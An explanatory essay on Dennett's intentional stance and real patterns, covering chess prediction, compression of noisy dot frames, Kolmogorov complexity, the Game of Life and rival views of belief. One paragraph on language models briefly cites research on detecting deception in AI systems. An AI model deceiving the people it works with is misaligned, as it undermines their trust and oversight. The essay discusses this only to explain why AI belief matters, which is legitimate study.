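# Real patterns and whether it is an objective fact that an AI system has beliefs and goals

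## What is the intentional stance, and why does it raise a question about what is real?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The system may be a person, an animal or a machine. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) introduced the idea in 1971 and defended it for decades because he thought it also answered the older question of what it is to have a belief. On his account, a system has beliefs and desires if this method predicts its behaviour reliably in a wide range of cases. Philosophers still disagree about whether that makes beliefs real features of the world or only a convenient way of speaking.

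"Intentional" is a technical term here. It refers to the way mental states are about things, and has little to do with doing something on purpose. Philosophers took the term from Franz Brentano, who used it in this sense in the nineteenth century. Unlike a stone, which is not about anything, a fear can be about a burglar, even when there is no burglar in the house.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

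*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains the idea through a chess-playing computer and an opponent who wants to predict its next move. She could take the physical stance, using the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to trace the effects of her input through the circuits to its reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for any human to calculate. People do take the physical stance towards computers when something has gone wrong, such as when they predict that an unplugged machine will not answer.

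Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do from what its parts are for, without considering their physics. Someone playing against a computer could predict its next move by following its program line by line, if she had it. She could work at several levels of detail, from the routines that propose strategies and test their consequences down to the transistors and switches. At every level, her prediction will be right only if the machine works as designed.

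In 1971 Dennett already judged that the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The opponent's best hope is then to take the intentional stance. She works out the most rational move, given the rules, the position and the aim of winning, and expects the program to play it. She now assumes that the program is well designed, as well as that the machine will not break down, and the extra assumption makes her prediction riskier. If the program plays endgames badly, she will wrongly expect a strong move, because her reasoning takes good design for granted.

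The same person can change stance when her purpose in dealing with the machine changes. Dennett assigned the intentional stance to the machine's opponent, the design stance to someone redesigning the program, and the physical stance to the repairman. He saw no inconsistency in moving between them.

### The steps of the intentional strategy

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the procedure for predicting a system's behavior from the intentional stance. The predictor first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. She then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

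Dennett gave rules for working out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have. One ascribes to it beliefs in all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. By this rule, a chess program believes that the pieces stand where they do, since it has a record of every move, and has no beliefs about the colour of the curtains. It may also have information about its opponent, for instance that she cannot see four moves ahead. One ascribes to people basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and a desire for whatever they believe to be the best means to these. The chess program gets a shorter list, with checkmate at the top and winning and defending pieces below it. The opponent can then predict that the program will leave her knight alone, because it knows that it would lose a rook by taking the knight and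 it wants to keep the rook.

False beliefs and strange desires need a special explanation. If someone mistypes a move, the program will have a false belief about the board, but explaining how it got that belief involves many true ones, about the rules and the rest of the position. Dennett concluded that any genuine believer must believe mostly truths. He treated rationality similarly, starting from the assumption that the system is perfectly rational and revising downward as its behavior requires. In practice people are slow to revise. Dennett had noted in 1971 that when a prediction fails, we suppose that the other person did not hear, or wanted something else, long before we suppose that he is irrational.

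Beliefs and desires also have to be attributed together. Giving away a queen for nothing is a blunder if a chess program wants to win but sensible if it wants to lose, so an observer can't infer either its beliefs or its goals from the move alone. Dennett admitted that this is circular, since inferring beliefs requires knowing desires and inferring desires requires knowing beliefs. For living things, he looked for a starting point in the needs of survival, the regularities of behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has produced a good design. A chess program offers a different starting point, since its makers built it to win.

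The intentional stance seldom predicts a chess player's exact move. A typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit, and Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that the stance can usually eliminate ninety percent of them. Its predictions are just as coarse outside chess. Nobody can predict a stock trader's exact orders from his beliefs and desires, though one may be quite sure that he will not buy shares in utilities today. Dennett counted this coarseness as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details of the machinery holds for many different kinds of machinery.

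### Folk psychology, propositional attitudes and agency

People used the strategy long before anyone described it. We explain and predict what others do by citing their beliefs, desires and intentions, an everyday practice that philosophers call folk psychology. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard that she will be at tonight's party, so we expect Jay to stay at home. We reach this conclusion easily, without knowing anything about Jay's brain.

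The states we ascribe to Jay are propositional attitudes, which are mental states whose content can be stated in a sentence. Jay believes that Sally will be at the party, the host may hope so, and somebody else may doubt it. These are different attitudes to the same proposition. When an attitude and the world don't match, belief and desire differ in which of the two has to change. If Jay believes that Sally is coming and she isn't, his belief is mistaken. If he wants her to stay away and she comes, his desire is unsatisfied but not mistaken.

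In this debate, an agent is a system that acts on its beliefs and goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins with a much broader sense, in which anything that causes a change in something else is an agent, such as acid when it dissolves a metal. It also reports arguments that some simple organisms act without representing anything. The standard conception in philosophy is narrower and ties agency to intentional action. The most familiar version of this conception defines intentional action as action that a desire and a belief together make reasonable.

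### Inner fact or interpretation

One can take the intentional stance towards the chess program without accepting that it really believes anything. Dennett made this explicit in 1971, when he wrote that his definition covered systems whose behaviour one can predict by ascribing beliefs to them, and that the predictions are the same whether one speaks of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or an information store. Some recent writers still understand the stance this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human, describes it as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implication.

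That is a fair report of the 1971 paper, but it does not fit Dennett's position in 1981. By then he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". This turned a technique of prediction into a theory of what belief is, and the theory faced a dilemma that Dennett himself laid out.

Some examples make belief look like an objective fact about the brain, and others make it look like a matter of interpretation. Either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you do not, and it seems that a sufficiently advanced science could tell which from the state of your brain, even if you refused to speak. On this picture, having a belief is like having a virus, a fact inside you that does not depend on what observers think. But Dennett also describes a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet, asked whether rabbits are birds,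 and swore when he heard that they are not. We would need a good deal of background before saying he really believed that rabbits were birds, and two sensible people might interpret the story differently. Here, having a belief looks more like having style or talent, where we would start by answering "it depends".

Both views have a problem. If having a belief is an inner state, like having a virus, then whenever we confidently say what someone believes, we are guessing about brain structures that almost nobody has examined. If beliefs are a matter of interpretation, a system might be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat has no need to think of it as wanting the room to be warm, and an observer far more intelligent than we are might have no more need to think of us as wanting anything. Dennett found it intolerable that whether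 something is a believer should depend on the observer's skill.

Dennett refused the choice, arguing that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon" which one can nevertheless discern "only from the point of view of one who adopts a certain predictive strategy". We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but not how well it would work. A correct prediction is not enough for the stance to succeed. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay still because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction would be correct, but we already knew the lectern would not move, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. Attributing beliefs to the chess program adds a great deal. In 1991 Dennett tried to say more exactly what is objectively there when the stance succeeds. His answer was a pattern, which counts as real if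 it allows a description of the data shorter than an item-by-item record.

Sympathetic readers disagree about how much objectivity this leaves. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary for readers concerned with AI safety, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only an objective fact about how well the stance models its behaviour for a given observer. That gives the observer a larger role than Dennett wanted. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher Christian List worries that Dennett's definition leaves agency "in the eye of the beholder". He proposes to treat the success of the stance as evidence of agency instead of as what agency consists in, just as physicists treat the success of explanations that cite gravity as evidence that gravity exists. This removes the dependence on observers, but it leaves open what agency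 is, a question Dennett's definition answered.

### The rival positions

The main positions in the dispute come apart over a plain sentence such as "the program wants to protect its queen".

Realism about beliefs and desires holds that they are real states, which a system has or lacks regardless of how anyone interprets it. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor held a strong version, which Dennett nicknamed "industrial-strength" realism. It requires beliefs and desires to match distinct structures inside the system, much like sentences in an inner code. On this view, the sentence about the queen is true only if the program contains a state that represents the queen's safety and functions as a desire.

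Eliminativism is the view that there are no beliefs or desires. Its best-known defender, Paul Churchland, regards folk psychology as a primitive theory that neuroscience will replace, as chemistry replaced the theory of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off. On this view, the sentence is false of the program and would also be false of a human player.

Instrumentalism is the view that talk of beliefs and goals is useful for prediction but not literally true. An instrumentalist playing against a chess program would still say that it wants to protect its queen, because thinking of it that way helps them win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) distinguishes a hard form, which denies that beliefs exist in any sense, from a soft form, which holds that they are real in a weaker sense, as the equator is.

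According to interpretationism, to have beliefs and desires is to be well explained by an interpretation that ascribes them. A program has a desire if ascribing it is part of the best way of making sense of what the program does, and no part of the machine has to correspond to that desire. The two leading interpretationists are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson, who started from the task of understanding a speaker of a wholly unknown language, thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, but Dennett did not require language. Dennett called his position a mild realism and compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which physicists use without expecting to find one by cutting an object open. His critics have often replied that this mild realism is really instrumentalism.

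### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) describes it formally as a probability distribution over sequences of text. An AI agent, as *AI Agent Systems* (2026) explains, combines such a model with a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, plans, uses software tools and acts. Whether such systems have beliefs and goals matters for their safety because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, a system with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. It also matters for responsibility, since List makes intentional agency a condition of free will, which many people regard as a precondition of blame. Finally, it matters for moral status. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines whether agents built on language models have beliefs and desires as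 part of asking whether anything can be good or bad for them.

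## What makes a pattern real and not merely imagined?

If beliefs and goals are patterns in what a system does, we need a way to tell a pattern that is really in the data from one an observer only imagines. Dennett worked out his test on printed dots because they are simple, easy to picture and uncontroversial. He hoped to show that his view of belief is quite possibly right, since a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler things, but he did not think that dots could prove it.

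### Six frames of dots

The example consists of six small pictures, labelled A to F, which Dennett called frames and which were all printed by one program. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black. This makes five black squares with white squares between them, a pattern Dennett named "bar code". The program also added noise. Dennett gave the noise ratio, best read as the share of dots flipped to the other colour, as 1 percent in frame D, 10 in B, 25 in A and C, 33 in E and 50 in F.

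The bars are easy to see in every frame but F. Even in E, about 67 of the 100 dots in a black square are black, compared with about 33 in a white square. In F, about half the dots in both kinds of square are black, and readers know only from Dennett that the same program printed it.

Dennett resisted saying that frame F contains the bar code, even to someone who knows how the frames were made, because an indiscernible pattern sounds like a contradiction. In the basic case, he thought, a pattern is something that could be recognised. But one observer may miss what another sees, so he needed a measure of what is discernible in principle. He used the number of bits needed to send a frame to someone else.

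### The compression test

The crudest way to send a frame is the bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn. Each dot takes one bit, so every frame takes 900 bits. The bit map is inefficient, but it works equally well for any frame, including one with no pattern.

Dennett combined this with a definition of randomness from Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory. Chaitin called a series random if the shortest computer program that specifies it has about as many bits as the series itself. Conversely, Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For frame D, the sender can say that there are ten rows of ninety dots, ten black followed by ten white and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more. The receiver can rebuild the frame exactly from this message, which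 in a suitable code is much shorter than 900 bits.

Dennett required that a description belong to an entirely general system, one that can deal with any frame of 900 dots. Without this requirement, sender and receiver could agree to call the frames by their letters. The message "F" would then take only three bits, and F would have as much pattern as D. A general system can't save bits this way, because there are 2^900 possible frames, and giving each one its own name requires names as long as the bit map.

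People can imagine a pattern in almost any scatter of dots, but imagining one doesn't make the dots compressible. There are 2^900 possible frames of 900 bits but fewer than 2^891 messages of 890 bits or less, so any code fixed in advance can shorten fewer than one frame in 500 by ten bits or more, and fewer than one in 500,000 by twenty or more.

### What the exceptions cost

Dennett gave a length only for the bit map, which takes 900 bits. The lengths of his other descriptions are worth calculating because the result for the noisier frames depends on how the sender lists the exceptions.

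The obvious way to send the exceptions is to number the dots from 1 to 900 and list the flipped ones. Identifying each one takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits. Frame D has about nine exceptions, which take 88 bits. Frame B has about ninety, which take 883, and the sender still has to describe the bars. At about 92 exceptions, or roughly 10 percent noise, the list is as long as the 900 bits needed to send every dot. By this code alone, the bars in A, C and E would not be a real pattern, although anyone can see them.

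Listing positions is wasteful, however. One can write down the same nine exceptions in 362,880 different orders, and the receiver has no use for the order. A better code numbers all the possible sets of nine exceptions and sends only the number of the right set, which takes about 70 bits. When a fraction p of the dots is flipped, an efficient list costs about 900·H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

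H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

If each dot is flipped independently with probability p, H(p) is the average number of bits per dot needed to record which dots were flipped. It is close to zero when flips are rare and reaches one bit at p = ½, where knowing about the bars doesn't help the receiver guess a dot.

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits if listed by position | Bits in an efficient code |
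|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| A, C | 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,915 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

Describing the bars adds the same amount to every row. In frame E the efficient code saves only 77 bits before that addition, so a wordy description of the bars would use up the whole saving. But Dennett thought of a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data. In a window ten times as large, with the same noise as E, the saving would be about 770 bits, and describing the bars would take hardly any more bits than before. In F there is no saving at any size, so describing the bars only adds length. This is why Dennett remarked that F's description would on average be trivially longer than the bit map. His remark holds for an efficient code, but a plain list of positions for F would be almost five times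 as long as the bit map.

So whether a frame counts as having a pattern depends on the code allowed, but not on anyone's opinion, because once the code is fixed, the length of the message can be calculated. Under Dennett's rule, it is also enough for some description of the frame to be shorter than the bit map, so the failure of one inefficient code does not show that there is no pattern.

Ordinary compression shows a similar gradation. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse made six checkerboard images with increasing noise, each 65 kilobytes before compression. According to Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?*, they compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. Data can contain more or less pattern, even though the rule for whether it contains any gives a yes-or-no answer.

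### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

The general measure behind the test is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(s), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a series s in a given programming language. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, Gładziejewski (2025) restates Dennett's rule in these terms: data contain a pattern if their Kolmogorov complexity is lower than their length. He holds that the reality of patterns rests on mathematical fact, since the observer does not decide whether a program accurately describes a regularity.

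Somebody still has to choose the programming language. Any program written in one general-purpose language will run in another if we put an interpreter in front of it, that is, a program that carries out instructions written in the first language. For two languages, 1 and 2, it follows that

K₁(s) ≤ K₂(s) + c

where c is the length of the interpreter. This constant depends on the two languages and is the same for every series.

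For a single frame of 900 dots the inequality guarantees very little, because an interpreter can be thousands of bits long. One could even design a language in which a one-bit program prints frame F, which repeats the trick with proper names by hiding the frame inside the language. For long series the constant hardly matters. A million dots with the noise of frame E can be compressed by about 85,000 bits, and a 10,000-bit interpreter is too short to cancel that out. The test is therefore most objective when there is a lot of data, and a sceptic can fairly ask why this language was chosen when there is little.

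Kolmogorov complexity (K) also can't be computed in general. Suppose a program a million bits long could calculate K for every series. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all series in order, calculates K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above two million bits. This program would be far shorter than two million bits, yet it would print a series that no program that short can print. So no program can calculate K for every series.

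Anyone can find an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, since every successful compression provides one. We can prove that a pattern is there by producing a description shorter than the data, but failing to find one does not, in general, prove that there is no pattern. It might be said that this does not threaten objectivity, because there is a fact about the shortest program whether or not any method would find it. Dennett's clause about what anyone can concoct expresses this view, so he has to accept real patterns that nobody will ever detect.

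Dennett's own frames are close to an example. He pointed out in a note that a computer's "random number generator" is a short routine, and that anyone with its description can reproduce the same endless series of random-looking digits. Such a series is not random by Chaitin's definition. The noise in the six frames came from a generator of this kind, so a large enough frame printed in the same way as F would have a short description, consisting of the printing program, the generator and its starting value, though nobody would guess it from looking at the dots. Describing F as bars plus a list of exceptions does fail, but Dennett limited his verdict to descriptions "in this system".

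Observers differ widely in which patterns they can detect. If we write the dots of a perfect bar code in hexadecimal, with one digit for every four dots, the top row begins FFC00FFC00, and a patient reader might notice the repetition. With the noise of frame B, about one digit in three is wrong, and Dennett thought people would struggle to tell the result from a random series. Knowledge also matters. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game accurately after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces stand on random squares. Novices find both boards equally hard. On Dennett's view, the patterns exist whether or not a particular observer can detect them.

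### Three attitudes to noise

People seldom need an exact copy. Dennett described three attitudes to noise and thought each picks out a real pattern in frame A. Someone who needs every dot describes the frame as bar code with exceptions at dots 7, 8, 11 and so on. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it is, describes it as bar code with 25 percent noise and counts A and C as the same pattern. Someone who ignores the noise calls it bar code.

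Only the exact description meets the test as Dennett stated it. "Bar code with 25 percent noise" is enough to print another frame of the same kind as frame A, but not to rebuild A itself. A note in The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* makes the general point that reproducing a whole statistical family of signals is easier than reproducing a single one, because randomness then compresses very well. For example, one can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. "Bar code with 50 percent noise" describes frame F, where the bars have disappeared, yet it is as short as "bar code with 1 percent noise". The length of the rule is therefore a poor measure of how much pattern there is, unless we also count the information the rule leaves out.

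Gładziejewski uses a standard measure that does this, the total description length of the data D under a model M:

TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to state the data given the model, which in practice means correcting the model's errors. Gładziejewski compares three models of the string 0110111001101110, leaving out the bits for the instruction to repeat and counting one bit for each error. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16 bits, with no errors. The second model is the best of the three because its total is the lowest, although it is neither the shortest nor the most accurate.

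He does not consider a better model, 01101110 written twice, which takes 8 bits and reproduces the string without errors. Comparing models finds only the best one that somebody has thought of, which may not be the best possible. The result also depends on how many bits each error adds. Naming one of sixteen positions takes 4 bits, so "repeat 01101111 twice", which gets two positions wrong, takes 16 bits in total, as many as copying out the string.

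### Two bettors on the same dots

Dennett illustrates the trade-off between a rule's simplicity and its accuracy with a story about two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code at the noise level of frame E and allows for being wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is much more complicated, but he expects to be wrong only 5 percent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones answers that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion.

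Jones can keep up with Brown by betting more often. With one-pound bets at even odds, Jones gains an average of 34 pence per bet and Brown gains 90. But Brown has to do a lot of calculating. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, he makes £1.02 while Brown makes 90 pence.

Over 900 dots, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits to specify and Jones's about 823, so Brown's full description is shorter if his extra rule takes less than 565 bits to state. Brown's would then be the better compression, but Jones's pattern could still be real. Dennett's rule requires only that a description be shorter than the bit map, and both can pass. He concluded that there may be no ground for calling one of the two right and the other wrong, and he drew the same conclusion about rival interpretations of a person.

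Scientists often find several patterns in one set of measurements. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, gives the example of the height of the sea surface around the world. One pattern is an ellipsoid, with the sea about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers explain by the Earth's rotation. This pattern is very simple but leaves large discrepancies. Another consists of broad hills and valleys, which oceanographers attribute to variations in the Earth's gravity. The sea around Iceland, for example, is some 150 metres higher than around Sri Lanka. Local patterns due to tides, currents and winds are even more complicated and follow the measurements more closely. An oceanographer has no reason to call one of these patterns an illusion just because another fits better.

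Which pattern is worth using depends on how quickly one can detect it, how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort one can spare. Dennett thought that evolution and culture had settled most such choices for us. He borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks individual insects while an anteater averages over an area full of ants. Scientists and engineers make similar choices deliberately, for example when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's because it is easier to calculate with and accurate enough. The observer's interests therefore help decide which real pattern gets used, but they don't affect how often predictions based on it succeed.

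### Compressing old data and predicting new data

Unlike the compression test, which involves only dots that are already printed, the bets are about a dot that nobody has seen yet. A pattern that supports better-than-chance predictions about unseen data is called projectible, and a pattern can compress the data without being projectible.

Aames (2021), in *Real Pattern Emergence*, gives the example of a fair die that comes up six on each of its first ten throws. The record compresses to "ten sixes". Someone who saw only the numbers, without knowing they came from a die, would probably predict another six, and would eventually be wrong. Aames proposes that compressibility shows a pattern is present, but only predictive power makes it real. McAllister also finds two separate criteria in Dennett's article, though he argues that neither can separate real patterns from bogus ones. The two are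 easy to confuse in the article because Dennett wrote of a pattern that "exists in some data—is real" when he stated the compression rule, but later had Jones defend the reality of his pattern by pointing to his winnings. It is clearer to keep "real" for patterns that pass the compression test and to say separately whether they are projectible.

Anyone who can predict a long series better than chance can also compress it. If sender and receiver both know Jones's rule, the sender need only list the dots that the rule gets wrong, which takes about 0.91 bits per dot in the series. Over a long enough series, this saves more bits than it takes to state the rule. Gładziejewski describes a family of compression methods, known as predictive coding, that likewise predict the signal and encode only the errors.

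Compression is evidence that a pattern is projectible, meaning that it will continue in new data, but doesn't guarantee it. Chance alone will very rarely produce a series that a code chosen beforehand can shorten by twenty bits. So when a long record compresses heavily, something other than chance probably produced it and may well go on doing so. The evidence is weaker if the observer tried many codes, or chose one after seeing the data. The process that produced the regularity may also stop. For example, ten rows of perfect bar code are a strong reason to expect an eleventh, but it won't appear if someone has switched off the printer.

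## Why would beliefs and goals count as real patterns?

Dots on a page don't move, whereas we use beliefs and goals to explain what a system does next. To connect the two, Dennett used an example of intermediate complexity, an artificial world that has only one physical rule but can contain a chess player.

### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off, and time passes in separate steps. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and one rule determines its next state. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

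Three cells that are on in a horizontal row show how this works. The middle cell has two neighbours that are on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it turns off. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three, so they turn on. After one step the row has become a column, and after another it is a row again.

An observer who takes the physical stance can predict such a grid perfectly, because the rule has no exceptions and every cell is visible. But she will soon notice larger patterns. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. Another, the eater, can destroy a glider in four steps. A bridge of cells forms between them and then dies of overcrowding, along with part of each pattern, and only the eater recovers.

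A glider is a real pattern by the compression test. On an otherwise empty 1,000-by-1,000 grid, a bit map of one moment takes a million bits. Describing the glider's position, direction and current shape takes about 24 bits, and someone who knows how gliders move can work out the later steps from that description.

She can also predict what will happen when a glider reaches an eater, without applying the rule to any cells. The prediction is a little risky because debris from an earlier collision might break the eater first. Generalisations about gliders and eaters need a qualification such as "provided nothing gets in the way", which the rule for cells never needs. Dennett compared this level to the design stance.

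The observer's list of what exists has also changed. It now includes gliders, which move, although the cells never do. Dennett asked whether gliders really move or whether there are only moving patterns of cell states, and whether those patterns would then at least be real. In 1991 he had asked when the "elements" of a pattern are real, but nobody doubts that the cells are real. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) accepted the philosopher John Haugeland's correction of this slip. Dennett had meant to ask about things such as the glider, which exist only as features of a pattern.

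### A chess player made of cells

Mathematicians have proved that gliders and eaters can serve as parts of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has the right program. Streams of gliders can act as the tape on which the machine stores its symbols. Dennett quoted an estimate by the writer William Poundstone that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10^13 cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would fill a screen three kilometres across. Anyone far enough away to see the whole screen would see only a hazy glow.

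Such a machine could run a chess program and play against itself. An observer could predict its next move without error by applying Conway's rule to every cell. But by Dennett's estimate, she would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, applying the rule about a billion billion times.

If she realises that the glow is a computer, she can read certain glider streams as symbols and follow the program instead. This saves an enormous amount of work, but she runs the risk that stray debris will break the machine mid-game, and she still has to trace the program line by line.

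If she also realises that the computer is playing chess, she can take the intentional stance. She reads the symbols as a position on the board, works out the best move, and predicts the glider stream that stands for that move. Her prediction could still be wrong if debris interferes or the program plays badly.

Her description is now far shorter, because a chess position takes about 240 bits and the cells take 10^13, though nobody could rebuild every cell from the position alone. The greater saving is in calculation. The starting arrangement and Conway's rule determine the whole game, so working out a longer game takes more calculation but not a longer description. Dennett called the saving "compression", but his test for a real pattern is based on the number of bits, not the time a calculation takes.

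Dennett called patterns like the chess player intellectual rather than visual. Squinting at the glow would not help an observer find them, but trying out interpretations would, as it does for a codebreaker with a new cipher text.

### The brick and the Martians

Dennett thought the intentional stance saves just as much work in our own world. If you throw a brick at someone, you can predict that she will duck, because she will see it coming and does not want it to hit her. To reach the same prediction through physics, you would have to trace the light from the brick to her eye and the chemical signals from there to the nerves that move her muscles. He thought this would never be feasible.

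One might reply that the saving matters only to creatures with limited minds, which brings back the worry that we might not be believers relative to a cleverer observer. The American philosopher Robert Nozick turned this worry into an objection, which Dennett retold in 1981. In it, Martians can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing share prices, without needing to think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell.

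Dennett answered that these Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. The market would have reacted in much the same way if he had dialled with another finger or chosen other words, or if a colleague had made the call. If the Martians do not see this, they have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who has not grasped that many different devices could do the job of a spark plug, and so does not understand the engine.

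A Martian could reply that it can calculate those alternatives too, by working out the physics of each possible telephone call and finding the same effect on the market every time. But that would only give it a list of cases, and it would need another calculation to tell whether a new case belonged on the list. Once it had a description that covered them all, such as "ordering 500 shares", it would have found the pattern that Dennett said it was missing.

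Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating countless details, including how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would seem inexplicable to the Martian, because the human did none of these calculations.

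Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw. A Martian who competes with a human already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win, so it is odd that it cannot see Mrs Gardner that way. He concluded that the Martians might fail to recognise us as rational agents but could not lack that concept, since beings that predict and communicate must apply it to themselves. Someone in an Oxford audience pointed out that the Martian could include its rival in its calculations, and then the rival's prediction would not surprise it. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled to see a mechanism produce a true sentence about the car with almost none of the information that the Martian had needed.

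Maraguat (2010), in *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, sides with Dennett against Nozick but calls his argument incomplete. Someone could accept that patterns of belief and desire are objective but still insist that only the particles really exist and that the patterns are a convenient way of grouping them. Maraguat argues that to rule this out, Dennett must also show that physical patterns are no more objective than mental ones. The stockbroker case suggests how. A Martian who tracked every particle in an oxidation reaction, without seeing how much the details could vary while the reaction stayed the same, would have missed the oxidation as well. Dennett was reluctant to go this far, and in 1991 he still wrote as if a neurophysiological bit map lay beneath everything else.

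Physics gives some support to Maraguat's proposal. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box of fluid. One theory describes about 10^24 atoms in empty space, and another describes a continuous substance that flows. Physicists can derive the second theory from the first, although the first does not mention fluids. Wallace regards the fluid as a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms, and as a real one because theories that include it explain and predict so much. He takes the same view of light, which travels through the electromagnetic field much as a glider travels across the grid. He argues that anyone who dismisses all higher-level things as useful fictions must dismiss atoms too, since physicists also describe atoms in terms of something deeper. But he thinks real patterns are only part of the answer, because it is hard to say exactly what it means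 to count patterns among the things that exist.

### Order without inner sentences

The chess player in Life plays sensible moves because a program inside it stores the position and searches for good moves. Fodor would expect something similar in people, with beliefs and desires forming a pure pattern in the brain whose effects we see through a layer of noise. The six frames of dots fit this view too, since each is a perfect bar code with noise added. So neither the chess player nor the frames show that a system can behave as if it had certain beliefs when nothing inside it matches them.

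In 1981 Dennett distinguished two empirical claims. The first, which he considered beyond serious doubt, is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do. The second is that a pattern in the brain with roughly the same structure produces the pattern in behaviour. He expected some loose version of the second claim to prove correct, mainly because nobody had imagined a plausible alternative in any detail. But he insisted that one can doubt it without doubting that the pattern in behaviour is real.

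In 1991 Dennett sketched an alternative. He began with a remark by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe about Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, in which a person moves from a goal, and a belief about how to reach it, to an action. Anscombe thought the account would usually be absurd as a description of actual mental processes, but it interested her because it describes an order that is present whenever people act intentionally. Dennett suggested that this order could be the statistical effect of many small processes, which selection has shaped because they lead to sensible action. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in a bird states those principles, and a brain could conform to a wise rule of thought in the same way.

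Dennett illustrated the idea with three more frames of dots. For the first, he scattered black dots so that they were densest around five evenly spaced positions and thinned out gradually in between, with no edges. To make the others, he repeatedly picked three dots at random, one above another, and gave all three the colour of the majority. Where each dot has a 70 percent chance of being black, at least two out of three will be black about 78 percent of the time, so dark areas get darker, light areas get lighter, and edges begin to appear. The last frame looks much like a bar code, although Dennett never used one to make the frames.

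Someone who looks closely can still tell this frame from the originals, because its edges are more likely to be a dot to one side of where they would be in a true bar code. Dennett thought that someone who knew this could still reasonably describe the frame as a bar code, since that is the simplest description.

Dennett and Churchland believed that language sharpens the pattern in people. Brain activity varies in countless ways, but words are discrete, so anything we say sounds definite. In a comic example Dennett gave in 1981, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. He thought ordinary conversation constantly forces us to express beliefs and desires more precisely than we held them, until it seems obvious that they are sentences stored in the head. The frames are only a metaphor for this process, showing that a sharp pattern can arise without a sharp original but not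 that brains produce one this way.

### Centres of gravity and causes

If beliefs need not be separate items in the head, they might instead be like centres of gravity, a comparison Dennett had long made. Two philosophers objected to it for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity are useful fictions. He argued that the attraction between the Earth and the Moon does not strictly involve two point masses, although treating it that way is accurate enough for many calculations. Since Dennett believed that the intentional stance picks out something real, Smith thought the comparison did not suit Dennett's view. Fred Dretske thought that centres of gravity are real, because the Earth pulls on every part of the Moon but the resultant force acts through a point.

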